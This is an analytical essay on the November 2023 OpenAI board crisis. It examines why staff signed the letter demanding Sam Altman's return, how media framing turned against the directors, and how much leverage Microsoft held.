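On the Monday morning, Murati and several others posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. Other staff insisted that the company was united, and *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) collects remarks such as "This is not a civil war". Such posts are partly campaigning, but the feeling behind them was plausibly real. Many of these people had worked very long hours together on a product that had become famous within a year, and they believed their team was about to disappear.

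Someone who mainly wants to keep working with the same colleagues will stay if most of them are staying, and will sign if most of them are threatening to leave for Microsoft. This kind of loyalty therefore strengthens whichever side is already winning. It might have helped the board if the first hundred signatures had been different.

The mission's role is harder to assess, because the directors and the executives who wanted Altman back both appealed to it. Even employees who cared a great deal about safety had little reason to think it was at issue. According to Engadget, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff in a memo that the dismissal came from "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with the company's safety or security practices. The directors gave staff no fuller account. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, which drew on sources close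 to the company and its board, reported that the directors, in their haste, had not planned for how incredulous employees would be.

To staff, the choice that weekend was between backing a board that would not give its reasons and saving a company that seemed to be collapsing. Someone could want AI to be developed safely, believe that OpenAI was the best place to do it, and sign the letter without feeling any contradiction.

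Some staff went further and opposed the governance structure itself. The magazine Reason (2023) quoted a post in which an employee who posts as "roon" wrote of the "total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions". Roon found Microsoft's ordinary commercial motives more reassuring. This view is coherent, but it is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had told its recruits about why a nonprofit was in charge. It is unclear from the letter how many other signers agreed.

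### Money

Many of the staff were weeks away from being able to sell their equity. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was negotiating a tender offer that would value the company at $86 billion. The sale, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, was in its final stages when Altman was dismissed. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that it could have closed the following month. The investors had not yet sent the money, and on the day the letter came out, Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

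Employees stood to make a lot of money from the share sale. OpenAI's valuation had been about $28 billion in April, according to the human-resources site HRKatha, so equity worth $1 million then would have been worth about $3 million at the sale's $86 billion valuation. The sale resumed after Altman returned. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. Shared equally among 770 people, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each. The real amounts must have been very unequal, and outside investors could sell too, but for many employees this was probably the largest payment of their lives. Altman's removal delayed the sale, but it closed by February 2024 at the same valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

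So the staff had a strong financial interest in Altman's return. It is less obvious that this interest gave any one of them a reason to sign. Consider an employee who cares only about money, with these figures, all of them invented:

- The employee's equity is worth $2 million if Altman returns (invented).
- It is worth $400,000 if he does not (invented).
- If almost everyone signs, the chance of his return is 80 per cent (invented).
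- If there is no letter, the chance is 30 per cent (invented).

With the letter, the employee can expect 0.8 × $2,000,000 + 0.2 × $400,000 = $1,680,000. Without it, they can expect 0.3 × $2,000,000 + 0.7 × $400,000 = $880,000. The letter is therefore worth $800,000 to this employee. If each of the roughly 770 signatures contributes equally to the letter's force (also invented), the employee's own signature is worth $800,000 ÷ 770, or about $1,040. The employee can expect the other $799,000 or so whether or not they sign.

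For someone who has no objection to the letter, the $1,040 that a signature earns through the share sale is enough reason to sign. Someone with serious doubts about Altman might well forgo that amount and leave the signing to others. Now suppose, using invented figures, that refusing carries a 5 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in later pay and promotion. The expected loss is $10,000, nearly ten times the gain from signing. On these numbers, the share sale explains why the staff as a whole wanted the letter to succeed, but a doubter signs mainly because of what might happen to people who don't.

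The figures are invented, and different ones would give different answers. Hardly anyone deciding whether to sign at two in the morning would do this calculation. But there would still be a gap between what the group gains and what one signature adds under most reasonable figures, because the gap comes from dividing by the number of staff.

There is little direct evidence on whether money influenced the signers. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, did not sign the letter. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million when it fired him in 2024, and that he turned it down because he would not sign the agreement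 that came with it. He had been there for less than a year, which gives some idea of what longer-serving colleagues had at stake. His case also suggests that a large financial interest was not decisive for everyone. Almost all the staff had some equity, so money can help explain why so many signed, but explaining why particular people did not would require knowing how much each person held.

### Pressure to conform

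Aschenbrenner said that he refused to sign "despite pressure to do so", but he didn't describe the pressure. According to The Irish Times, staff also pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Few other people have described such pressure publicly under their own names, which one would expect whether there was little of it or a great deal.

Refusing was hard because the letter listed signatories by name and the company's managers openly supported it. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) named Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap alongside about 500 other staff. Most employees would have found their own boss, or their boss's boss, already on the list. Those who had not signed also became easier to notice as their number fell, from 265 when the first copy leaked to 68 on the last leaked list and 33 at the reported final count. If Altman won, he or anyone else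 could work out who had not signed.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how decisions like this can build on one another in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In a threshold model, each person joins an action once enough others have joined. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start a riot alone, the next has a threshold of 1 and joins once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first rioter brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 people have joined.

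If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start rioting, but nobody would join, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The riot would end with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a violent mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter warns that one cannot infer what a crowd's members wanted from what the crowd did.

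His second crowd also helps to explain why the first names on a letter matter so much. If one more person in that crowd will act whatever the others do, two people start, the two with a threshold of 2 join them, and those four bring in the people with thresholds of 3 and 4. This continues until everyone has joined, so one extra person at the beginning turns a riot of one into a riot of 101. At OpenAI, several senior executives signed at the start, enough to carry the count past quite a few gaps in people's thresholds. This is one more reason to take seriously Toner's complaint that Murati didn't realise how much her own choice would influence others.

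Granovetter defines a threshold as the point at which joining seems worth it to a person, for whatever reason, so his model covers more than timid people following the herd, though it is often read that way. Three OpenAI engineers might each have waited for 300 signatures for a different reason. The first might have feared being conspicuous. The second might have thought a threat to resign was useless if only ten people made it. The third might have been unsure about the board and treated 300 colleagues' opinions as evidence. All three would have signed at the same point, though only the first would have been giving in to pressure.

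Nobody knows the real thresholds, and the speed of the signing does not reveal them. Five hundred people could have signed in a night because each signature prompted more, or because they were all furious about Shear's appointment that evening and needed no encouragement.

### Who left afterwards

The order of signing does offer one indirect test. If early signers were keen and non-signers unhappy, the non-signers should have been quicker to leave OpenAI later. In the autumn of 2024, after Murati and two other senior leaders announced their departures on the same day, an outside observer compared the leaked lists with the people known to have left:

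| Group | Staff | Known departures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by the first leak | 505 | at least 24 | 4.8% |
| Signed between the first and last leaks | 197 | at least 13 | 6.6% |
| Had not signed by the last leak | 68 | at least 19 | 27.9% |

People who were not on the last leaked list left at nearly six times the rate of the first 505 signers. Missing data alone are unlikely to explain such a big difference. The difference between the early and later signers means very little, because 13 later signers left and nine or ten would have left at the early signers' rate.

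The table is an imperfect measure of loyalty for several reasons. The counts are minimums, because the observer could confirm only the departures that had become public, and one or two of the people counted may not have been full-time employees. The figure of 68 is 770 minus 702, so it depends on a press estimate of the headcount. If 737 people eventually signed, about half of those 68 did so after the last leak, and some of the rest may have been on holiday or asleep. The signing document reportedly crashed under the traffic, which made adding names slow, so some people may have signed late because of the delays and not because they hesitated.

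The larger problem is that 11 of the 19 non-signers who left had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its co-leads, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Aschenbrenner said the company had also decided not to keep its promise to give the team's work 20 per cent of its computing power. People whose project is running out of resources tend to leave, whether or not they signed a letter six months earlier. At least eight signers from the same group, including Sutskever, had also left by then.

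Without the eleven, 8 of the remaining 57 people left, or 14 per cent. This is about three times the rate for early signers, so the team does not explain the whole pattern. But eight is a very small number, and one of the eight was Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who could have worked anywhere.

Even a solid link between not signing and leaving would have more than one explanation. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi wrote that, at best, those who disliked the company's direction left because they felt unwelcome or thought their work was doing harm. He also raised the possibility that the company froze them out. Aschenbrenner's case partly supports this second explanation. By his account, before he was fired, an OpenAI lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board crisis. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for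 raising security concerns to board* noted that OpenAI had accused him of leaking a sensitive document, which he denies, and had not answered a request for comment. If his account is accurate, anyone who signed in November to stay out of trouble had judged the situation correctly. But it is one man's account of his own dismissal, and it cannot show what the other 700 were thinking.

Employees who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily support the board, just as Murati's signature didn't mean she had confidence in Altman. By Monday morning, Aschenbrenner thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost too much of the employees' trust. He objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board. It did ask for two independent directors, so he presumably meant that two weren't enough to oversee Altman. Leike didn't sign either, but he said publicly that the board should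 resign.

### How far the motives can be separated

Two of the letter's best-known signers had accused Altman of dishonesty or supplied the evidence, so the letter was not a vote on his honesty. If Sutskever's testimony is true, not everyone signed only for money. The non-signers were concentrated in one safety team, although those researchers had equity and faced the same list of names as everyone else. This suggests that people's attachment to their immediate group and its work influenced whether they signed.

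Beyond this, the motives are very hard to separate, mostly because Altman's return satisfied all of them. It brought back the leader, kept the team together, rescued the share sale and put the signers on the winning side. An employee who cared about only one of these would have acted the same way as one who cared about another. Pressure to conform is especially hard to measure, since people who gave in to it signed the same letter as people who sincerely agreed. If OpenAI compared the time of each signature with that person's equity and team, it could at least check whether the people with the most to lose signed first. An anonymous survey that week would have been more useful.

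The way the dispute ended is a little more informative than the signatures. The staff had demanded that all the directors resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat, Hurd did not return, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately rejoined the board. There was no mass resignation, so most signers evidently did not consider a complete change of directors worth quitting for once Altman was back. An offer of a new, competent board with a different chief executive would have been a much better test of how many people signed for Altman himself, but the staff never had to vote on one.

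## How did the public story turn against the board?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors were almost the only people giving the public a reason for Sam Altman's removal. By Monday, most of what people read about it came from Altman's colleagues, his investors or unnamed sources, and much of it was about the directors' conduct. Most of the staff who signed the letter that week had little other information.

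### Four stories about one dismissal

*Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the 1993 passage in which the communication scholar Robert Entman set out the four parts of a frame: problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy. Entman stressed that a writer frames events mainly by choosing which parts of them to emphasise.

Entman's example was American news about foreign affairs during the Cold War. Reporters using the Cold War frame treated certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and favoured American support for the other side. Such a report can influence readers without saying anything false, because reporters select which facts to include. A reader who never hears that the rebels also had a grievance about land, for example, won't notice the omission.

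At least four stories about Altman's removal were in circulation that November:

| Story | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dishonest executive | The board cannot supervise the company | Altman's lack of candour | He broke the directors' trust | A new chief executive |
| A botched dismissal | The company is in chaos and nobody knows why | Inexperienced directors in a hurry | Careless, whatever their reasons | Explain the decision or reverse it |
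| A coup by people afraid of AI | A small group is holding back a useful technology | The directors' beliefs about AI risk | Zealots misusing a legal power | Replace them with people from business |
| A company betrayed by outsiders | Years of the staff's work may be lost | Directors who hardly knew the company | Reckless and disloyal | Bring back Altman and Brockman, and remove the board |

Only the first story gives a reason to keep Altman out. A person could believe it and also think the board botched the dismissal, as Sutskever apparently did. But the botched-dismissal story doesn't depend on any view of Altman's honesty, so people who distrusted him could tell it as comfortably as his friends. That probably made it the most damaging of the three.

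### Who told which story

The directors gave the first public account of Altman's removal. In OpenAI's announcement, they wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no example. The announcement covered Murati's qualifications in far more detail than Altman's conduct. The directors called her "uniquely qualified" and expected a "seamless transition", so they had vouched for her judgement just before she began working to reverse their decision. They also wrote that Greg Brockman would stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours.

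When the Associated Press (2023) asked what the lack of candour had been about, a company spokesperson did not immediately reply. At a company-wide meeting about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision, and Sutskever answered that he could not go into details. This account of the meeting comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

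Brockman gave the public its first detailed account on X that Friday night. He wrote that Sutskever had asked Altman to join a video call at noon, that every director except Brockman was on it, and that Brockman had learned of his own removal from the board a few minutes later. These details had no bearing on whether Altman had misled anyone, but they gave readers a scene to picture, which the board's charge of a lack of candour did not. The word "coup" was in headlines the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) paired it with the board's own phrase about candour. A coup is normally an illegal seizure of power, so the word took away the directors' one clear advantage, which was that nobody had shown they lacked the right to dismiss Altman.

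Over the weekend, unnamed sources supplied much of the news. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) is a running list for Fortune, and nearly every item is about what Altman, the executives or the investors were planning. Three anonymous people told the *New York Times* that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman, but then wavered and missed a five o'clock deadline. The Information obtained a memo in which Jason Kwon told staff that OpenAI was "optimistic" about bringing back Altman and Brockman.

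Some of these reports were premature, because the directors held out until Tuesday, but they could still matter. On Granovetter's threshold model, an employee who reads on Saturday that Altman's return is nearly settled has good reason to side with him by Sunday. Readers also couldn't tell whether a source wanted to inform them or to rush the board.

The betrayal story spread mostly through short public posts. On Saturday night Altman wrote on X that he loved the OpenAI team, and Murati, the interim chief executive, replied with a blue heart. Many employees posted hearts too. The hearts made no claim that directors could correct, but reporters could count them and see that Murati had sent one.

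The story that the directors were frightened zealots had more mixed origins. Sutskever was known for worrying about AI, and Oreskovic listed a Fortune headline about why he was "so worried about AI superintelligence going rogue". Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI very seriously. Robison reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Toner denied on X that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work, but only after she had stepped down. If she was right, the directors went through the crucial days without denying a false story that harmed them.

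Two people whose support the board needed then agreed with parts of the case against it. Emmett Shear, the chief executive the directors had just appointed, wrote on X that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that the process had been handled very badly. On Monday Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. After that, nobody working at OpenAI was publicly defending the original decision.

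The most dramatic report came on Wednesday 22 November, too late to affect these events, as the two sides had already agreed on Altman's return. Reuters reported that before the dismissal, researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery connected with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and one of its sources described it as one item in a longer list of grievances. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. The directors' later testimony about lying and resistance to oversight fits The Verge's account much better. The Q* story probably caught on because it involved a secret invention and a frightened scientist, and because the official explanation gave so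 little detail.

### Why the directors gave no examples

Legal risk may be one reason the board gave so little detail. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, notes that communication specialists urge quick and full disclosure, but organisations often delay or say nothing because they fear the legal consequences. A detailed accusation that Altman had lied might have led to a defamation claim or a dispute over the terms of his departure. Toner also faced legal pressure from inside the company. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign at once, and she called this an intimidation tactic.

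Legal risk only partly explains why the directors withheld their evidence. They had already taken on much of that risk by saying publicly that their chief executive was not candid, without the benefit of showing their evidence. Caution about publishing the details also doesn't explain why they wouldn't give OpenAI's senior executives a single example in private.

The directors may also have been protecting witnesses. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter whose biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, was published in 2025, reported that they felt unable to reveal how much of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. This is a convincing reason for withholding the memo, since most or all of its screenshots were hers. But the directors could have described what they knew first-hand, such as their surprise at ChatGPT's release, their doubts about the start-up fund and the disputed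 remark about Toner, without exposing any employee.

None of those examples was damning on its own. According to the magazine's account of Hao's book, Sutskever said that the material contained no single decisive piece of evidence, and that the directors had lost trust because of the material as a whole. Toner made a similar point in 2024, when she said that Altman could always come up with some "innocuous sounding explanation" for any one case.

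If the board had given a list of examples, reporters would have questioned each one, as the release of ChatGPT shows. The board learned of it from social media, which sounds extraordinary for the most famous product in AI. But *The Atlantic* had reported that OpenAI's staff thought of ChatGPT at the time as a "low-key research preview", and the model underneath it had been available to developers for months. A board that met a few times a year might not have expected to hear about a preview. Whether the omission was serious depends on what else Altman reported to the directors and whether they had asked about forthcoming products, which the public does not know.

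Finally, the directors had little ready to say because they had expected Murati to explain their decision. According to Hao's book, they told her about it by video on the Thursday evening, and she expressed confidence that she could explain it to the other executives and to Microsoft. They also thought OpenAI's name would attract a good successor. If this account is accurate, the directors did have a communications plan of sorts, but it depended on Murati, who was later the first to sign the staff's letter.

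The directors held back the memo because they needed to protect Murati, and poor preparation explains most of the rest of their silence. They could have published two or three modest first-hand examples and admitted that no single one would justify a dismissal. That accusation would have been weaker than the public expected, but readers could have judged it for themselves.

### Experiments on credit, blame and disclosure

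The public readily credited Altman with ChatGPT. In an early report on the dismissal, O'Brien (2023) wrote that Altman had "catapulted ChatGPT to global fame", though hundreds of people had built it. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich named this tendency "the romance of leadership" in 1985. They looked at how often the press and academic journals wrote about leadership, and ran three experiments in which people explained a company's results. According to Bligh and Schyns's summary in *The Romance Lives On*, when results were extremely good or bad, people credited or blamed the leader more than the staff or outside events, even though these were equally likely causes. Meindl thought this belief in leaders was comforting because it makes a confusing world seem to be under someone's control.

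ChatGPT was an extreme success, so the theory predicts that people would give Altman a great deal of credit for it. A 1987 follow-up by Meindl and Ehrlich seemed to show that such credit also makes the company look better. They gave 111 business students a fact sheet on a firm, with the same figures but one of four explanations for its success: its leadership, its employees, the market or changes in regulation. Students who read about the leadership rated the firm as more profitable and less risky. The explanation accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in students' ratings of overall performance.

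That result has not held up well. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in *The Romance of Leadership*, repeated the experiment with 292 business students and then with 448 working adults. Neither sample gave reliable evidence that crediting the leader improved people's view of the firm. When they combined the samples, the only measure that differed was a general rating of how positive the firm's performance seemed. It averaged 7.38 when the performance was attributed to leadership, 7.31 when attributed to employees and 6.88 when attributed to regulation. Two further studies with new conditions didn't support the finding either.

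The failed replication does not affect the 1985 claim that people over-credit leaders, but it does make it harder to argue that OpenAI looked valuable to outsiders mainly because they romanticised Altman. Praise for the staff worked about as well in the experiment, and Altman and his colleagues were posting praise for the staff. American chief executives may also really have come to matter more to their companies' results, as Quigley and Hambrick (2015) argue. If so, some of the credit was deserved, and people had some reason to fear losing Altman.

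Bligh and Schyns also describe work by Gibson and Schroeder, who found that blame for failure rises to the top of a hierarchy, and that people blame groups less than individuals. A board is a group at the top, so the first finding suggests it would get more blame and the second suggests less. The coverage quickly shifted from "the board" to Sutskever, presented as the worried scientist, and Toner, presented as the effective altruist, and both became easier to blame.

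In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how competing arguments affect people's opinions. In one of their two experiments, adults and college students read about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some saw one argument for or against it and others saw several. The researchers had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong, such as preserving open space in favour and the economic cost against. The other experiment used an extremist group's request to hold a rally. In both, the strength of an argument mattered more than how often people saw it. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, leaving opinions close to what they would have been without either. A weak argument had little effect against a strong one, and sometimes pushed people towards the opposing side.

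The weakness of the board's public argument explains the events of November 2023 better than the sheer volume of support for Altman. The board could have made a strong argument from the allegation that Altman had misled a colleague about a safety review, but it published a weak version without the facts. Meanwhile, the public could see OpenAI's president resigning and its staff in revolt. The vague accusation may even have hurt the directors, since people who cannot assess a charge tend to wonder about whoever made it.

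*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on "stealing thunder", which means disclosing bad news about yourself before someone else does. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had taken a prohibited donation. An oversight committee revealed the donation in one version, and the politician confessed in the others. In some of these he also explained why he was coming forward or how he had found the problem. Across the six experiments, these explanations made the confessor seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert, even when he added nothing about the offence itself.

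The comparison with people who disclose their own bad news is loose, because OpenAI's directors were mainly accusing someone else. But they also had weaknesses of their own to disclose: they had not heard Altman's side, no product was in immediate danger, and some of their evidence came from people they could not name. If they had admitted this on Friday and explained why, their silence about the rest might have looked like discretion. Within days other people had told the public much of this, and the directors' silence looked incompetent.

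The experiments make it plausible that a fuller statement would have helped, but they don't show by how much. The participants read a page or two about strangers and gave their opinion a few minutes later, with nothing at stake. OpenAI's staff had their own experience of Altman, equity worth a great deal, and colleagues sending them messages all night. Personal knowledge might make people harder to sway, while hearing one version repeatedly from friends might make them easier to sway. Chong and Druckman's experiments come closest to these conditions because their participants saw both sides, but even they could not have measured how much a frame influences people who also have a job offer from Microsoft.

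In *Managers’ and Investors’ Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness*, Joe, Louis and Robinson (2009) followed firms that *BusinessWeek* had put on its lists of the worst boards in 1996, 1997 and 2000. Of the 50 firms, 34 took visible steps to improve their governance, according to Talking Biz News. The researchers concluded that the press exposure forced companies to act and made shareholders better off. That share is hard to interpret on its own, because many American companies were reforming their boards in those years anyway, but the study is still good evidence that directors dislike public embarrassment and respond to it.

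They may not respond usefully. *Watchdog or lapdog?* describes firms that made largely symbolic changes to their boards' independence, protected their managers' interests and still won favourable coverage. Journalists can easily report that a board has new members, but it is much harder for them to tell whether those members will stand up to the chief executive. After the settlement, OpenAI could point to two experienced new directors and an outside investigation, but the public couldn't tell from either whether Altman had become more candid.

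### What came out between 2024 and 2026

Toner began to add detail to the first story in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events inside the company and in some cases "outright lying to the board". Besides ChatGPT, she cited the start-up fund and Altman's attempt to push her off the board. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked. Her account was far more specific than anything the board had published in November.

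Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that he was disappointed Toner kept revisiting these issues. He cited the WilmerHale review and the letter in which more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. The employees had signed it without seeing the board's evidence, and OpenAI was now citing their signatures in response to that evidence.

The two books of 2025 made it harder to blame the dismissal on two outside directors with strange beliefs. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. She and Hagey both described senior executives taking complaints about Altman to the board before he was dismissed. Hao's account also makes the dismissal look less like a coup, because it shows that directors had discussed what amounted to a year's probation. Toner had at one point suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing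 them after 12 months, but Sutskever objected that Altman would meet the goals and the problem would remain.

*The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman in April 2026, the month the trial of Musk's lawsuit began. Witnesses at the trial then made the accusations under oath, and their testimony was widely reported. The coverage also reached people who had missed the earlier accusations, since fewer of the prospective jurors had heard of Altman than of Musk, according to the Associated Press. During the weekend of his dismissal, Altman had asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad". Her reply, "Sam this is very bad", was part of the evidence and became a popular meme.

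But Elon Musk's lawyers were now presenting Toner's and Murati's evidence, and readers who might have believed it could see that Musk was a competitor who wanted Altman out. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* treated the case as a question of whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, and found neither side's story reassuring. When asked about the charge that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity", Altman said it was difficult to wrap his head around "that framing".

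Altman's reputation for honesty had clearly suffered in the press by the end of the trial. It is less certain how much the wider public changed its mind, because coverage and memes are a poor substitute for repeated polls asking the same question.

### Why Altman kept control

Over five days in November 2023, a few directors were deciding whether to keep Altman out, and a few hundred employees were deciding whether to let them. Almost everything that might have helped the board's case became public at least four months later, when D'Angelo was the only director who had voted for the dismissal still on the board. Hao's readers had no vote on Altman's position, and the new board, which did, had given him back his board seat in March 2024 after the WilmerHale investigation. To remove him, its members would have had to admit a serious mistake.

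Acting on the evidence also put more money at risk than before. A share sale had valued OpenAI at $86 billion in the winter of the dismissal. By the trial it was valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anyone who wanted Altman gone in 2026 over something he had told the directors in 2023 had to explain why it was worth risking that much money. Many of the employees most likely to make this argument had left. The court might have compelled action, but the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

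Publishing the same facts on the Friday might not have saved the board. Murati and Sutskever knew most of them and signed the letter anyway, because they thought the company was about to collapse. But ordinary employees were choosing between a board that would tell them nothing and colleagues they liked, and a few checkable examples would have given some of them a reason to wait. The letter had about 500 names by Monday morning. The directors needed to convince only enough of those people to slow the signing while the board looked for a chief executive the staff would accept.

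## How much power did investors and suppliers have?

Microsoft had no vote on Sam Altman's removal and almost no warning of it. According to GeekWire, a technology news site whose reporters read more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. A Microsoft executive later testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. Yet four days after the dismissal, Altman asked Nadella by text which people he would accept as OpenAI directors.

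### Computing power and money

At the trial, the judge asked Sutskever whether anyone could have made the technology powerful without a great deal of capital. Sutskever said the difference was like that "between an ant and a cat", and that without funding "there is no big computer" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and it invested in stages. Its first $1 billion came with an option to add another, and it agreed to up to $2 billion more in 2021 before committing $10 billion in early 2023. Before each stage, it could review OpenAI's results and decide whether to continue. Murati's notes from 2022 recorded that the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next investment.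 Microsoft therefore influenced OpenAI's priorities well before Altman's dismissal, even though it had no seat on the board.

Microsoft also had a veto over some decisions. Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI needed approval for "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. The approval had to come from a majority of the outside investors in its capped-profit company, weighted by how much each had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. The veto did not prevent the directors from dismissing Altman. But Microsoft, which had the most to lose, could probably have blocked the merger with Anthropic that they discussed that weekend, one of their main alternatives to taking him back. Microsoft still held these rights in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure.

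It is much less clear that Microsoft ever threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. Oreskovic relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, that other investors planned to team up with Microsoft to make that threat. The messages GeekWire describes contain no such threat. On the Friday, Nadella (2023) said publicly, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team".

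Cutting OpenAI off would also have hurt Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, GeekWire reported. He said it had therefore diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told its board to expect a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. OpenAI's directors therefore had some reason to doubt that Microsoft would cut OpenAI off. But they still needed Microsoft's goodwill, because OpenAI would soon want far more computing power.

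### The licence

The 2019 deal gave Microsoft a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so Microsoft could keep selling products built on the existing models if OpenAI collapsed. In a statement on the Friday, Nadella assured customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need". At the trial, he said "It all just doesn't disappear" about a possible collapse.

Microsoft's existing access to the technology weakened the directors' bargaining position. A board that controls a valuable technology can normally expect a large partner to compromise to keep access to it. Because Microsoft already had access, it mainly stood to lose the people who would build the next models, and the board was rapidly losing them too.

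Under the licence terms in force in November 2023, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence. This power was nearly useless at the time because hardly anyone would have believed the declaration, and the staff who would build the future models were threatening to leave. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave that decision to an independent panel and extended Microsoft's rights to 2032 regardless of what the panel decides.

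### The offer to hire everyone

On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues", and said in the same post that he looked forward to working with Emmett Shear. The offer extended to every OpenAI employee, according to Field.

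Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because employees were already planning to quit en masse, California Insider reported. Scott's emails support this account. He wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Microsoft therefore did not start the revolt, but its job offers made leaving much easier.

A threat is credible if the person making it would be willing to carry it out. Suppose an engineer will earn equity over the next few years that is worth $2 million if OpenAI recovers and $800,000 if the board stands firm, and another employer would offer $500,000 (the figures are invented). The engineer can sign a letter threatening to quit, but would lose $300,000 by quitting. A director who suspects this can ignore the letter. If Microsoft offers to match the full $2 million, quitting is worth $1.2 million more than staying, and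 the engineer would keep the same boss and most of the same colleagues.

Microsoft's own estimate was far larger than these invented sums. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that absorbing the team would have cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the equity they had not yet earned. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff, although a few senior people would presumably have received much of it. The total was also nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

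Microsoft might not have been able to carry out the plan. Fortune (2023) called it "a merger of sorts" that would have caused alarm, and competition regulators might well have investigated. Nadella said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing". But he thought it would be worse if the staff went to competitors, and told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band." That fear gave Microsoft good reason to spend the money. The directors had about a day to judge whether it would, and if they were wrong they would have lost most of the company.

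### Other investors and customers

The evidence about OpenAI's other investors is thin. The Forbes report relied on anonymous sources and described only a plan to threaten lawsuits. The investors had also signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their returns, which would have made it harder to sue over losses. Even a weak lawsuit can be frightening, particularly to independent directors who owned no equity and had nothing to gain financially from fighting it. The investors in the staff's tender offer had a simpler option, which was to withhold their money.

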